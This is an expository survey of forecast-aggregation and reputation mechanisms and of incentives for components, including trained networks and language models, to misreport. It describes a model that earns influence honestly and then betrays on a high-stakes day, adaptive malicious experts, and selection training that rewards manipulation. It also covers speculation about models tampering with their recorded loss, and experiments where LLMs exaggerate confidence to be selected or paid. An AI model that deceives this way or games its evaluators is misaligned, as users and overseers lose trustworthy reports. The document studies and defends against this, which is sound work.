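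*Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) gives each trader a belief and a utility function, which together determine the trader's best bet at any price. The choice of utility function determines how the market combines beliefs. The next table compares three utility functions in a market of equally wealthy models that give rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Utility of wealth | Resulting combination | Price |
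|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no debt allowed | Weighted median | 0.600 |
| Logarithmic | Wealth-weighted average | 0.567 |
| Exponential | Normalised geometric mean of the beliefs | 0.578 |

Traders with different utilities can share one market, which can then combine their predictions in ways a standard formula wouldn't. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (2012) describes markets that outperformed individual classifiers and random forests on classification tests.

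Storkey's traders optimise as price takers, choosing how much to buy at a given price without considering how their purchases might move it, even if they own most of the wealth. Storkey presents this assumption as a way to illustrate equilibrium, not as a claim about how a working market would operate. As the Kelly example shows, the wealth-weighted average in the second row would change if a rich trader took its own influence on the price into account.

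### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to describe a single reasoner. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it knows whether they are true, and a deductive process settles more of them each day. The probability it assigns to a statement is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true.

A trader in this setting is a program that decides what to buy and sell from the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without one. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that meets this standard. (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*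 (2017), a shorter account, takes "efficiently computable" to mean that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days.)

This guarantee covers a much wider range of traders than the classifier markets do, because it doesn't assume a particular betting rule. A program may wait, reverse its earlier trades or use any other strategy it can compute quickly enough, and it still can't make unlimited profits at limited risk.

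The criterion achieves this without making the traders honest. They are strategies and need not have beliefs to report. The forecast is the price, which meets the criterion if no strategy can beat it in the long run. A trader may still make a limited profit, and the prices may be poor for a long time before they improve. The definition takes the sequence of prices as given, so it doesn't cover a trader that accepts losses in order to move them.

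## Components that build up influence in order to use it

So far, the components' goal has been weight itself. A component may instead use weight to push the combined forecast, or the decision that depends on it, in a particular direction. A supplier, for example, might want a forecast that leads a buyer to order more. Such a component can build up weight by reporting its beliefs honestly for years, then misreport on the one occasion that matters. The idea is familiar from the theory of repeated games. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a player in such a game may profit from a reputation for being a type that it is not.

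### One round with high stakes

Suppose an aggregator averages the reports of three rain models for 1,000 days, using Hedge with a learning rate of 0.047. Model A reports honestly for the first 999 days and has a quadratic loss of 0.15 a day, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. By the last day it has 98% of the weight.

On that day, a dam operator also uses the forecast to decide whether to release water before a storm, so an error does 1,000 times as much harm as usual. Model A believes the chance of rain is 0.95 but reports 0. The other two models report 0.9, and it rains.

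| | Combined forecast | Loss | Loss × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A reports 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.003 | 3 |
| Model A reports 0 | 0.016 | 0.968 | 968 |

Model A's own losses over the other 999 days total about 150, so this one report does more than six times as much harm as all the model's honest errors.

The regret guarantee still holds. Regret weights every day equally, so one bad day can add at most 1 to it, and the bound for this series is 47. If the series continued, model A's share would fall only from 98.2% to 98.1%. A truthful update such as the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) would not prevent the misreport either, because model A no longer benefits from its share.

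### Lying at intervals

A component can also do damage over a whole series by alternating between lies and the truth. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies an aggregator with two components, one honest and one malicious, that each report 0 or 1. The honest component is right with probability μ. The malicious one knows every outcome in advance and chooses its reports to maximize the aggregator's total absolute loss. The aggregator uses multiplicative weights, multiplying a component's raw weight by a constant ε after each error.

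If the malicious component must fix its whole plan at the start, lying every time is close to the best it can do. The aggregator soon gives it almost no weight, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the loss the honest component would have incurred alone.

A malicious component does better if it can adapt. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) analyse a simple cycle in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*. With μ = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the malicious component lies while its share is 1/2. When the honest component contradicts it and is right, the malicious component's share drops to 1/3. It tells the truth until a mistake by the honest component brings its share back to 1/2, and then lies again.

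In the long run, the malicious component lies in one round out of five. The aggregator loses 0.6 on average in those rounds and 0.133 in the others, so its overall average loss is 0.227 a round instead of 0.2. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², or 0.36 here. Finding the best strategy is not hard, since Etesami and colleagues give a method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of rounds.

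The extra loss persists because the learning rate is fixed. If the rate in round t is √(8 ln 2 / t), the average returns to 1 − μ. Bayraktar and colleagues use a standard bound that limits the extra loss over N rounds to

2√(N ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8),

which is about 373 for 100,000 rounds. The simple cycle costs about 2,670 over the same period at the fixed rate.

However, a falling rate makes a single late betrayal easier. By round 1,000 the rate is about 0.074. A component with 98% of the weight could then lie more than 50 times in a row before its share fell to one half, even if the honest component were right every time. At the fixed rate, its share would fall that far within six lies.

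### Influence that a component has to earn

Recommender systems have faced this problem for years, because sellers want good ratings for their own products. A side market once sold high ratings for articles on Digg, a site that recommended articles. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a safeguard that gives each component a reputation, R, and uses it to cap the component's influence. The components report in sequence. With the quadratic loss, the limiter works as follows.

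1. The combined forecast stands at *q* when the component reports *p*.
2. The aggregator moves the forecast a fraction β of the way from q to p, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. After the outcome, the component's reputation changes to R + β(ℓ(q) − ℓ(p)).

A component gains reputation if its report was better than the previous forecast and loses reputation if it was worse. If the forecast is 0.5 and a component with a reputation of 0.2 reports 0.9, the forecast moves to 0.58.

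| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the forecast before the report | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Loss of the forecast after the report | 0.176 | 0.336 |
| Change in the forecast's loss | −0.074 | +0.086 |
| Change in reputation | +0.048 | −0.112 |

Because the loss is convex, the component's reputation rises by less than the good it does and falls by more than the harm it does. No loss exceeds 1, so its reputation can fall by at most β, which is never more than R, and so never becomes negative. The component's total net damage therefore cannot exceed the reputation it started with. If every identity starts with c/n, an attacker with n identities can do at most c of net damage, however it divides the damage among them.

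Like WSU, the limiter rewards honesty in a component that seeks influence, because the component's next reputation falls in proportion to its own loss.

In their 2008 summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami argue that attackers will have no incentive to attack once damage is limited. That seems too strong, because the bound is on net damage. A seller could rate hundreds of other products honestly and then use the resulting reputation to promote one bad product. Users would be no worse off overall than without the seller's ratings, but the seller might still make a large profit.

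The limiter as described would not stop model A on the day of the storm either. After 999 days of useful forecasts, model A could have a reputation far above 1. If it reported last, it could set the combined forecast by itself and lose at most 1 unit of reputation.

Resnick and Sami also point out that their measure of damage covers only the immediate change in the forecast. In a recommender system, one false rating can also distort the predictions the system makes after later ratings arrive, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can anticipate this. Traders who bluff in prediction markets exploit the same kind of delayed effect, but they must guess how other traders will react.

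### What newcomers and false identities cost

A small starting reputation protects the aggregator by limiting the influence of all newcomers, including good ones. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5 before each event, and an honest newcomer reports either 0.9 or 0.1, favoring the correct outcome 90% of the time. While its reputation is below 1, each success multiplies it by 1.24 and each failure by 0.44. At the typical growth rate, a newcomer that starts with a reputation of 0.001 needs about 62 events to reach full influence.

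That starting point would suit an aggregator that accepts total damage of 1 from an attacker with 1,000 identities. For the same protection against 10,000 identities, it would have to start newcomers at 0.0001, which would lengthen the wait by about 21 events. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the total information the limiter discards from an honest component is at most of order log(n/c).

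They also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no system with the same protection can discard less in the worst case. This is because lucky guesses can look like skill. If 1,000 false identities guess at random on ten yes-or-no events, on average about one of them gets all ten right, and the aggregator cannot distinguish it from a component that knows the answers. An aggregator can therefore protect against an unlimited number of identities only by ignoring everyone.

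Splitting a stake between several names gains nothing in a one-shot wager under the weighted-score mechanism, but in a reputation system each new name brings another c/n of unearned influence. A component that has used up its reputation can also return under a new name, so n has to cover every identity it may create over the life of the system.

### A guarantee for every honest group

The limiter works best when an aggregator receives many reports from the same components. But in a large online community, two people who meet may have no shared history. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers N users who meet in pairs over T rounds and decide each time whether to interact. An interaction gives each user a payoff between −ρ and ρ, and each sees only their own payoff.

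The protocol keeps a probability of interacting for every pair of users, starting at 1. As reports of payoffs arrive, a learning algorithm gradually lowers these probabilities between users whose interactions go badly and raises them where interactions go well. Christiano proves that for every set H of users who follow the protocol,

total payoff of H ≥ payoff of H if its members had interacted only with each other − O(ρ(NT²)^(1/3)).

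(The O notation omits a constant factor.) The guarantee holds for all such sets at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist, and the honest users may be a small minority. It requires payments between users, interactions that are equally valuable to both users on average, or a setting in which users choose among items such as films.

The limiter's guarantee covers the harm that an attacker can do to the forecast for one user, or for a group that receives the same recommendations. Christiano's guarantee is broader, comparing what an honest group achieves with what it could have achieved if it had known from the start whom to trust, but it gives weaker protection against false identities. An identity's net damage under the limiter never exceeds its starting reputation, whereas each dishonest user under Christiano's protocol can add up to order ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' combined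 shortfall, where k = T/N is the number of rounds per user. This bound grows without limit as k increases, and Christiano says the bounds are not tight enough to discourage someone who can easily create identities.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. Suppose 10% of users are honest and ρ is 1. Ignoring the constant, the average honest user's shortfall is at most k^(2/3)/0.1. After 1,000 rounds per user, this bound is 1,000, or 1 a round, which rules out almost nothing. After a million rounds, it is 100,000, or 0.1 a round. Christiano estimates that the kind of community he has in mind would need tens of thousands of interactions per user, and thinks better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

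Under the protocol, a user can gain by slightly understating its payoffs, because its obligations to others depend on what it reports. Christiano sketches an argument that this incentive to misreport is unavoidable, based on the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that no mechanism can always get a buyer and a seller with private valuations to trade efficiently without outside money. But if a user lies too much, soon nobody will want to interact with it.

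The possibility of a single high-stakes betrayal loosens the bound, which is proportional to ρ, the largest possible payoff. If one interaction in the series could cause a loss 1,000 times as large as the rest, the whole bound would be 1,000 times as large. Christiano lists this as an open problem and hopes for a bound in which rare, extreme losses count only about once per user. Such a bound would still allow each dishonest user roughly one serious betrayal.

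### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

In all these systems, an outcome eventually exposes a false report. This may not happen when forecasts determine which action someone takes. Suppose a town must build one of two flood barriers and asks for the probability that each would hold. It will learn only whether the one it builds holds, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) study what happens when the town builds the barrier with the higher forecast. They first consider a single expert and prove that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, guarantees honest reports. For example, the quadratic loss is symmetric, and an expert may believe that A would hold with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If the expert reports honestly, the town builds A and the expert expects a loss of 0.24. If the expert instead reports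 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the town builds B and the expert expects a loss of only 0.09, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm construct a scoring rule that avoids this problem for one expert, but they prove that no such rule exists for a market with several traders, because a trader can always gain by exaggerating. A market scoring rule pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, so a trader wants the town to choose the action whose forecast that trader can improve most.

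Suppose the market puts A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and a trader believes 0.7 and 0.6. If the trader reports honestly, the town builds A, and the trader earns nothing because the market's forecast for A already matched its belief. If it reports 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the town builds B, the barrier less likely to hold. The trader then expects to earn 0.09 for correcting B's forecast, and nobody tests its false report about A.

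*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) restores honest reporting by making the decision partly random. The town might give the barrier with the higher forecast a 0.9 probability of being built and the other a 0.1 probability. It then divides the trader's payment by the probability it gave the barrier it built, as aggregators do with losses under bandit feedback. The trader's expected payment is therefore the sum of its improvements on both forecasts, whichever barrier is more likely to be built.

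| Trader's report (A, B) | Expected payment, higher forecast always wins | Expected payment, 10% chance for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Honesty is strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the town were certain not to build B whenever B's forecast was lower, the trader could report 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1 for B without changing the decision or its own payment, so an honest report would earn no more than some dishonest ones.

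Because the town chooses partly at random, it sometimes takes the action that looks worse, which in the example lowers the barrier's average chance of holding from 0.70 to 0.69. The town could reduce the chance of building B to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the payments for B by 1,000. The trader would receive 330 if B held and owe 270 if it failed, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 before. Chen and colleagues prove that reducing the risk of a bad action always increases the organiser's worst-case loss. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this financial risk to a third party.

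Organisers can run a decision market by trading contracts instead of paying scores. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) report in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that traders' expected payoffs are the same either way, although the spread of actual payoffs may differ. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used decision market scores in a simulation to train learning programs that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

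These payments make honesty best only for a trader with no other interest in the decision. A contractor that would make 1,000 from building B could report 0.65 for B and just under 0.65 for A. This would raise B's chance from 10% to 90%, an expected gain of 800 for the contractor, and lower its expected payment by only 0.005. To deter this misreport, the town would have to multiply all payments by 160,000. The town could instead let the probability of each action change gradually with the forecasts, which would remove the sudden jump that lets a small misreport gain so much, but it would then build the worse barrier more often when the forecasts were close.

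### What the safeguards cost

An aggregator can limit the damage from a misreport like model A's by capping every component's weight or by adjusting its learning rate for the stakes. The next table shows the effect of both measures on the series with one high-stakes day. The last column shows the most the aggregator could lose on the 999 ordinary days compared with following model A from the start.

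| Safeguard | Model A's final share | Cost of the last day | Extra loss on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 968 | 23 |
| No share above 40% | 40% | 212 | 60 |
| Learning rate adjusted for stakes | 37% | 185 | 65 |

A cap is simple and works without advance knowledge of which day will matter. But it gives worse components more weight every day, and a component can get around it by entering under several identities unless the aggregator prevents this. If model A had entered twice under a 40% cap, its two copies could have held 80% of the weight.

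The cap also reduces a component's incentive to misreport if the aggregator rewards accuracy. Suppose a component receives s times a quadratic score and values each unit of change in the combined forecast at v. If it holds a share π of the weight, its best misreport differs from its belief by πv/(2s), which moves the combined forecast by π²v/(2s). Halving the component's share therefore cuts the distortion in the combined forecast to a quarter.

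Adjusting for stakes means multiplying each day's loss by that day's stake, sₜ, which changes the Hedge bound to (ln K)/η + (η/2)Σₜsₜ². In this series the best learning rate falls from 0.047 to about 0.0015, and the bound rises to 1,483. That is more than the 1,000 at stake on the last day, so the guarantee rules out very little. The aggregator is safer mainly because it learns so slowly that no component becomes influential.

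The influence limiter gives firmer protection when it measures reputation in the same units as the stakes. A component then needs a reputation of 1,000 for full influence on the last day. If model A had earned 100, it could move the forecast only 10% of the way to its report. The damage it could do would be limited to the good it had already done plus its small starting reputation. But the same 10% limit would apply to an honest warning. If the forecast stood at 0.02 and model A reported its true belief of 0.95, the combined forecast would rise only to 0.113, and the dam operator might not release the water.

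Both stake-based methods require the aggregator to know the stakes before the outcome, and a component may understand them better than the aggregator does.

Random testing deals with a different weakness, which is that a false report can prevent its own test. It would not have helped with the storm, because everyone finds out whether it rains. Testing sometimes means taking the action that looks worse, so the possible harm depends on how bad that action might be. A website can show a few visitors the less promising of two headlines, but a town cannot reasonably build a barrier that it expects to fail. An organiser could test only the decisions where mistakes do little harm, but a component that can recognise those decisions could report honestly on them and misreport on the rest.

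## When training produces components that seek weight

Model A misreported on the day of the storm because the example assumed that it seeks weight. A trained network has only the tendencies that its training reinforced, and these may not include seeking weight. Whether the strategic model fits a network therefore depends on how its developers trained and selected it.

Developers might train a rain model on the loss of each forecast, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for gaining weight, being selected or being paid. They might also train many models and keep those with the most weight. Models that happen to shade their forecasts could then survive even though training never rewarded shading.

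| Training process | What it reinforces | What a proper loss ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on each forecast's loss | Reports closer to the outcomes | Honest reports, as far as the model can learn them |
| Reinforcement learning with weight as the reward | Reports that led to more weight | Nothing, unless the weight update is also truthful |
| Keeping the models with the most weight | Whatever the survivors have in common | Honest reports only if the records are long |

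### Training on each forecast's own loss

Suppose a network reports *p* on days when the chance of rain is *b*. The quadratic loss has an average slope of 2(*p* − *b*), so gradient descent raises reports that are below *b*, lowers those above it, and stops at *b*. The aggregator's weights don't appear in this formula, so the network would learn the same reports, including any errors, whether the aggregator used Hedge, the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) or any other rule.

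The case is more complicated if a forecast affects the outcome. For example, if a forecast of a petrol shortage makes drivers fill their tanks, a reported probability of p might make the true probability of a shortage 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Report | Resulting probability | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a report like 0.6 a fixed point, because it matches the probability it brings about, and a report like 1 performatively optimal, because no other report has a better expected score. Although the loss is proper, the report with the best expected score differs by 0.2 from the probability it brings about.

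Gradient descent still settles at 0.6. It treats each recorded outcome as unaffected by the report, so the average slope of the loss is zero where the report equals the probability it produces. A training process that tried different reports and compared their average losses would settle at 1. The training method can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the loss function stays the same.

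### The Predict-O-Matic argument

Demski (2019) argues more generally in *Partial Agency* that this kind of training produces myopic predictors. The fictional prediction machine in his short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, from the same autumn, became the debate's example.

A network that answers two questions in turn might make the second much easier by answering the first slightly worse. Training immediately penalizes the parts that produce the worse answer. On the second question, it reinforces whichever parts benefit from the easier question, and these need not be the parts that made it easier. Parts that gave up nothing on the first question share the reward, so the manipulative pattern may not "make rent", in Demski's phrase, meaning that it may not recover its initial loss.

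For example, suppose the manipulation adds 0.05 to the first loss and takes 0.20 off the second. If ten patterns are equally good at exploiting the easier question and share the credit evenly, the manipulative one is credited with only 0.02 of the reduction, which is less than the 0.05 it added. It would gain overall only if fewer than four patterns shared the credit. A forecaster that misreports today to gain influence later is in the same position, so training on each forecast's loss should tend to remove the habit.

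Demski himself raises the most serious difficulty. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for outputs that serve its own goal. The same structure would then both set up the manipulation and exploit it, and other parts would have too little information to share the credit. An inner optimiser might also give perfectly myopic answers throughout training while having longer-term goals, and its training losses would not reveal them.

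One reader replied that such a model might come to aim for a low recorded loss, and eventually tamper with the computer memory that stores it. Another thought this unlikely, because training tends to favour simpler goals that don't require a detailed understanding of the computer. Neither offered an experiment, and Demski describes his own essay as "very rough intuitions".

The argument also applies only to training that assigns credit to individual parts of a network. If developers keep or discard whole models, a model that makes its later questions easier gets the full benefit, because the part that lost out by doing this survives with the rest.

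### How population-based training revealed a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Predicting more than 0.5 raises the learner's expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but lowers its loss in the next.

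In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward should count, and a learner passed the test by defecting. They expected myopic learners to be safe because changing the environment increases reward only in later rounds.

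They then added population-based training, a standard method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

Learners almost never failed either test without this extra step, but with it, learners in large populations often sacrificed current performance for later gains, even though the losses and rewards hadn't changed. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include a learner that cooperates by chance and does unusually well. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because the filter could copy such learners more often.

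Learners cooperated even when the filter acted after every round and used only that round's reward, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Suppose five learners all cooperate, and learner 1 switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the filter copies it over learner 2. In the next round learner 2 also earns 0.5, because it cooperated in the previous round, but learner 1 now earns −0.5. After that both defectors earn −0.5 while the others earn 0, and the filter soon replaces them. (Krueger and colleagues follow this example for two rounds and say that the cycle then repeats, but by their table of rewards defection dies out, which strengthens their point.) A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it tends to be playing in an environment that its earlier cooperation has improved.

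The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With the discount factor at zero, the learner still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers chose the starting state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

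To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next to arrive. Rotation brought failures in both tests close to the level without population-based training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting. Rotation didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests. Population-based training increased these changes only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

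The recommender had a single hidden layer, and each player in the prisoner's dilemma had one parameter, so these results show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is in large models. Later research has also tried to remove such incentives by changing the score. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proves that predictors have no incentive to influence a decision when the organiser evaluates them jointly in a zero-sum competition, so there is no such incentive for a filter to reveal.

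### Filtering on a short record

A filter can also favour exaggeration when no report affects any later round. Suppose two models correctly believe that the chance of rain is 0.7 every day, but one reports 0.7 and the other reports 0.9. The exaggerating model's quadratic loss is lower by 0.08 on each rainy day and higher by 0.32 on each dry one, so its total loss is lower whenever more than 80% of the days have been rainy.

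| Days before the filter acts | Chance that the exaggerating model is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 31 | 13% |
| 99 | 1% |

If developers discard the lower-ranked model after a single day, they will usually keep the wrong one. A proper loss gives honest forecasts a better score only on average, so developers need a long record to pick the honest model reliably. Over a short record, this selection resembles a contest with one prize, except that exaggeration can win without any model reasoning strategically.

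Under Hedge, normalising the weights does not affect this filter. The weights of all the models in a pool are divided by the same total, so the models rank in the same order by normalised weight as by total loss. Normalisation matters if the developers run each candidate in a separate pool and compare their final shares. A candidate that shades its forecasts away from its rivals' can then finish with a slightly higher average share than an honest one.

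Developers could avoid a ranking by copying models in proportion to their WSU shares. In any one generation, a model with accurate beliefs would then get the most copies on average by reporting honestly.

### Rewarding a model with its weight

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards. When the reward is weight, training could in principle produce any misreport that increases weight under the aggregator's rule. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At γ = 0, the model should in theory report honestly under WSU and shade its reports slightly under Hedge. At higher values, even WSU gives a small incentive to shade.

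In practice, a model has to discover a misreport from noisy rewards, and some are much easier to find than others. Suppose a learner tries two reports many times each and compares the average rewards. If σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two rewards, the difference is as large as its standard error after about

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / gain²

trials of each. The next table applies this to several earlier examples. In the first three rows the reward is the model's normalised weight under multiplicative weights, and all its rivals report 0.

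| Reward | Belief | Best or winning misreport | Gain | Trials of each report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, two rivals, η = 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.504 | Under 0.0000002 | Over a billion |
| Weight, two rivals, η = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.00018 | 450,000 |
| Weight, nine rivals, η = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.00095 | 3,700 |
| Selection if it beats a rival at 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 12 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because real training methods share information between similar events and can reduce the noise. But the differences are large enough that the ordering should hold. A model rewarded for coming first could learn to exaggerate almost immediately, while one rewarded with a normalised weight and trained at a low learning rate might never learn to shade its reports.

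The Q-learning result suggests a further risk, because a component's weight carries over from one round to the next. If developers reward a model with its current share of the weight, a reporting habit may score well because of weight it gained in earlier rounds, so setting γ to zero would not necessarily make the model myopic. Rewarding the change in its share instead would reduce the problem.

### Language models that compete for selection

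Developers often combine several language models or copies of one model, and use each one's stated confidence to decide which answers to follow. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show why adding a proper score to the payoff may not keep these statements honest. If selection is worth B and the quadratic score has a weight of λ, overstating confidence by d costs λd². A model just below the cutoff for selection therefore gains by exaggerating whenever

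B > λd².

With B = 0.1 and λ = 1, a component can gain by exaggerating by up to 0.32 if that wins it selection. Making the score 100 times as important lowers this limit to 0.032, but no finite weight on the score reduces it to zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 web-search queries, with six language models competing for two places on each. They first recorded each model's answer, evidence and confidence, then held these fixed and asked the same model for its confidence again under different payoffs. In the neutral condition, the payoff gave the model no reason to change its report.

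| Payoff | Average change from the neutral condition | Average distance from the first report | Models below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus quadratic score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

In the neutral condition, simply asking again moved the reports by 0.185 on average, so without this control most of the distance in the last row would have looked like shading. The difference of 0.070 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.088) is more reliable evidence of shading. However, the neutral reports probably weren't scattered at random around the first ones, since none of them crossed the cutoff.

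In another test, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report without identifying the best one. Under selection plus the quadratic score, the average distance from the first report was now 0.325, and 75.3% of models below the cutoff moved above it. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that models exaggerate more when they can see the payoff from doing so.

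Zhou and colleagues then cancelled the benefit of selection by subtracting its value from a selected model's payoff, but kept the quadratic score. With the same kind of model and the same tool, the average distance fell to 0.007, and only 2.1% crossed the cutoff. Under a more complex rule, which also lowers a model's payoff for displacing others, the average distance was 0.014 and 0.8% crossed. Both remedies require the organiser to know what selection is worth to each model, and to check a random sample of answers that includes some it didn't select.

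*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a model that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it. Before each task, the model learns its chance of success and states either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't find out whether the model would have succeeded, as with bandit feedback. If success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 5, and the fee is 1, she should delegate when the model's chance of success is above 0.6.

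In the two-round version, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, she would treat a failure after a high report as bad luck, so the model could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. Exaggeration is the model's only best response once it gives enough weight to the current fee relative to the later one. A model may also understate its confidence to avoid a test it expects to fail, but only if the user thinks honest models are a minority.

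When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in this role and told it the true probabilities, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. It exaggerated more when the payoff favoured the current fee, as the theory predicts for a model with a fragile reputation. But it did the same when its reputation was secure, and it exaggerated less where the theory predicts constant exaggeration. They calculate that its reports would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A more sceptical user couldn't recover 71% of that loss, because it comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

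Giving the model its true chance of success rules out ignorance as an explanation. A general habit of sounding confident could still explain part of the 56%, but not why the reports changed with the discount factor.

Some research on routers, programs that choose which model should handle a request, assumes that models or their providers will exaggerate. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulates ten models, three of which overstate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. A router that follows these claims always picks one of the three and gets an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 from choosing at random and 0.95 from knowing the true quality. The researchers built in the exaggeration, so the simulation measures its possible damage but not its likelihood. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) has providers estimate their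 models' abilities in an auction designed to make truthful bids the best choice.

### Telling shading from miscalibration

Stated confidence can be wrong even when a model has no incentive to misreport it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a small model the same question 16 times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The model gained nothing from more weight. Weighted voting beat simple majority voting on eight classification tasks, so the reports contained useful information about which answers to trust. This result doesn't establish that the reports were calibrated, which would require answers given with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time.

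A combined forecast can also be overconfident even when each component is calibrated. Suppose two models, starting from even odds, each give an answer an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, multiplying the odds correctly gives 16 to 1, or 94%, but if both models use the same evidence, the correct figure is still 80%. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) reports this kind of overconfidence when models' log-odds are pooled, and reduces it by discounting for the shared evidence.

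An aggregator's designer therefore can't infer shading from overconfidence alone. Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating shading, because they change the payoff while keeping the evidence the same. But they, like Arghal and colleagues, describe the incentives to models that have already been trained. Their results show that language models can respond to a stated reward for influence. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on weight would make a model shade its reports without being told about a reward.

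Such an experiment could use events with known probabilities, like draws from an urn whose contents the prompt describes. The model's belief would then be clear, and its rivals' forecasts would give it no new information. Researchers would train copies of one model with different rewards, showing each copy its rivals' forecasts, and then test the copies on new draws without mentioning weights. The following theoretical predictions assume nine equally weighted rivals, η = 0.5 and an event with a probability of 0.5.

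| Reward during training | Report if all rivals say 0 | Report if all rivals say 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low quadratic loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Next share under WSU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Next share under multiplicative weights | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A model that was simply overconfident would give the same report in both columns. One that copied its rivals would move its report towards theirs, whereas shading moves it away. The rewards should be each report's expected share, averaged over both outcomes, because a gain of 0.00095 would otherwise be hard to detect in the noise of individual draws.

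Researchers could test the effect of filtering by training a varied population of models on quadratic loss alone and repeatedly keeping those with the most weight. They would filter one group after every draw and another after every 100 draws. If exaggeration spread only in the first group, the likely cause would be selection on short records, since training would not have rewarded weight in either group.

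## Working systems that weight or pay models by their record

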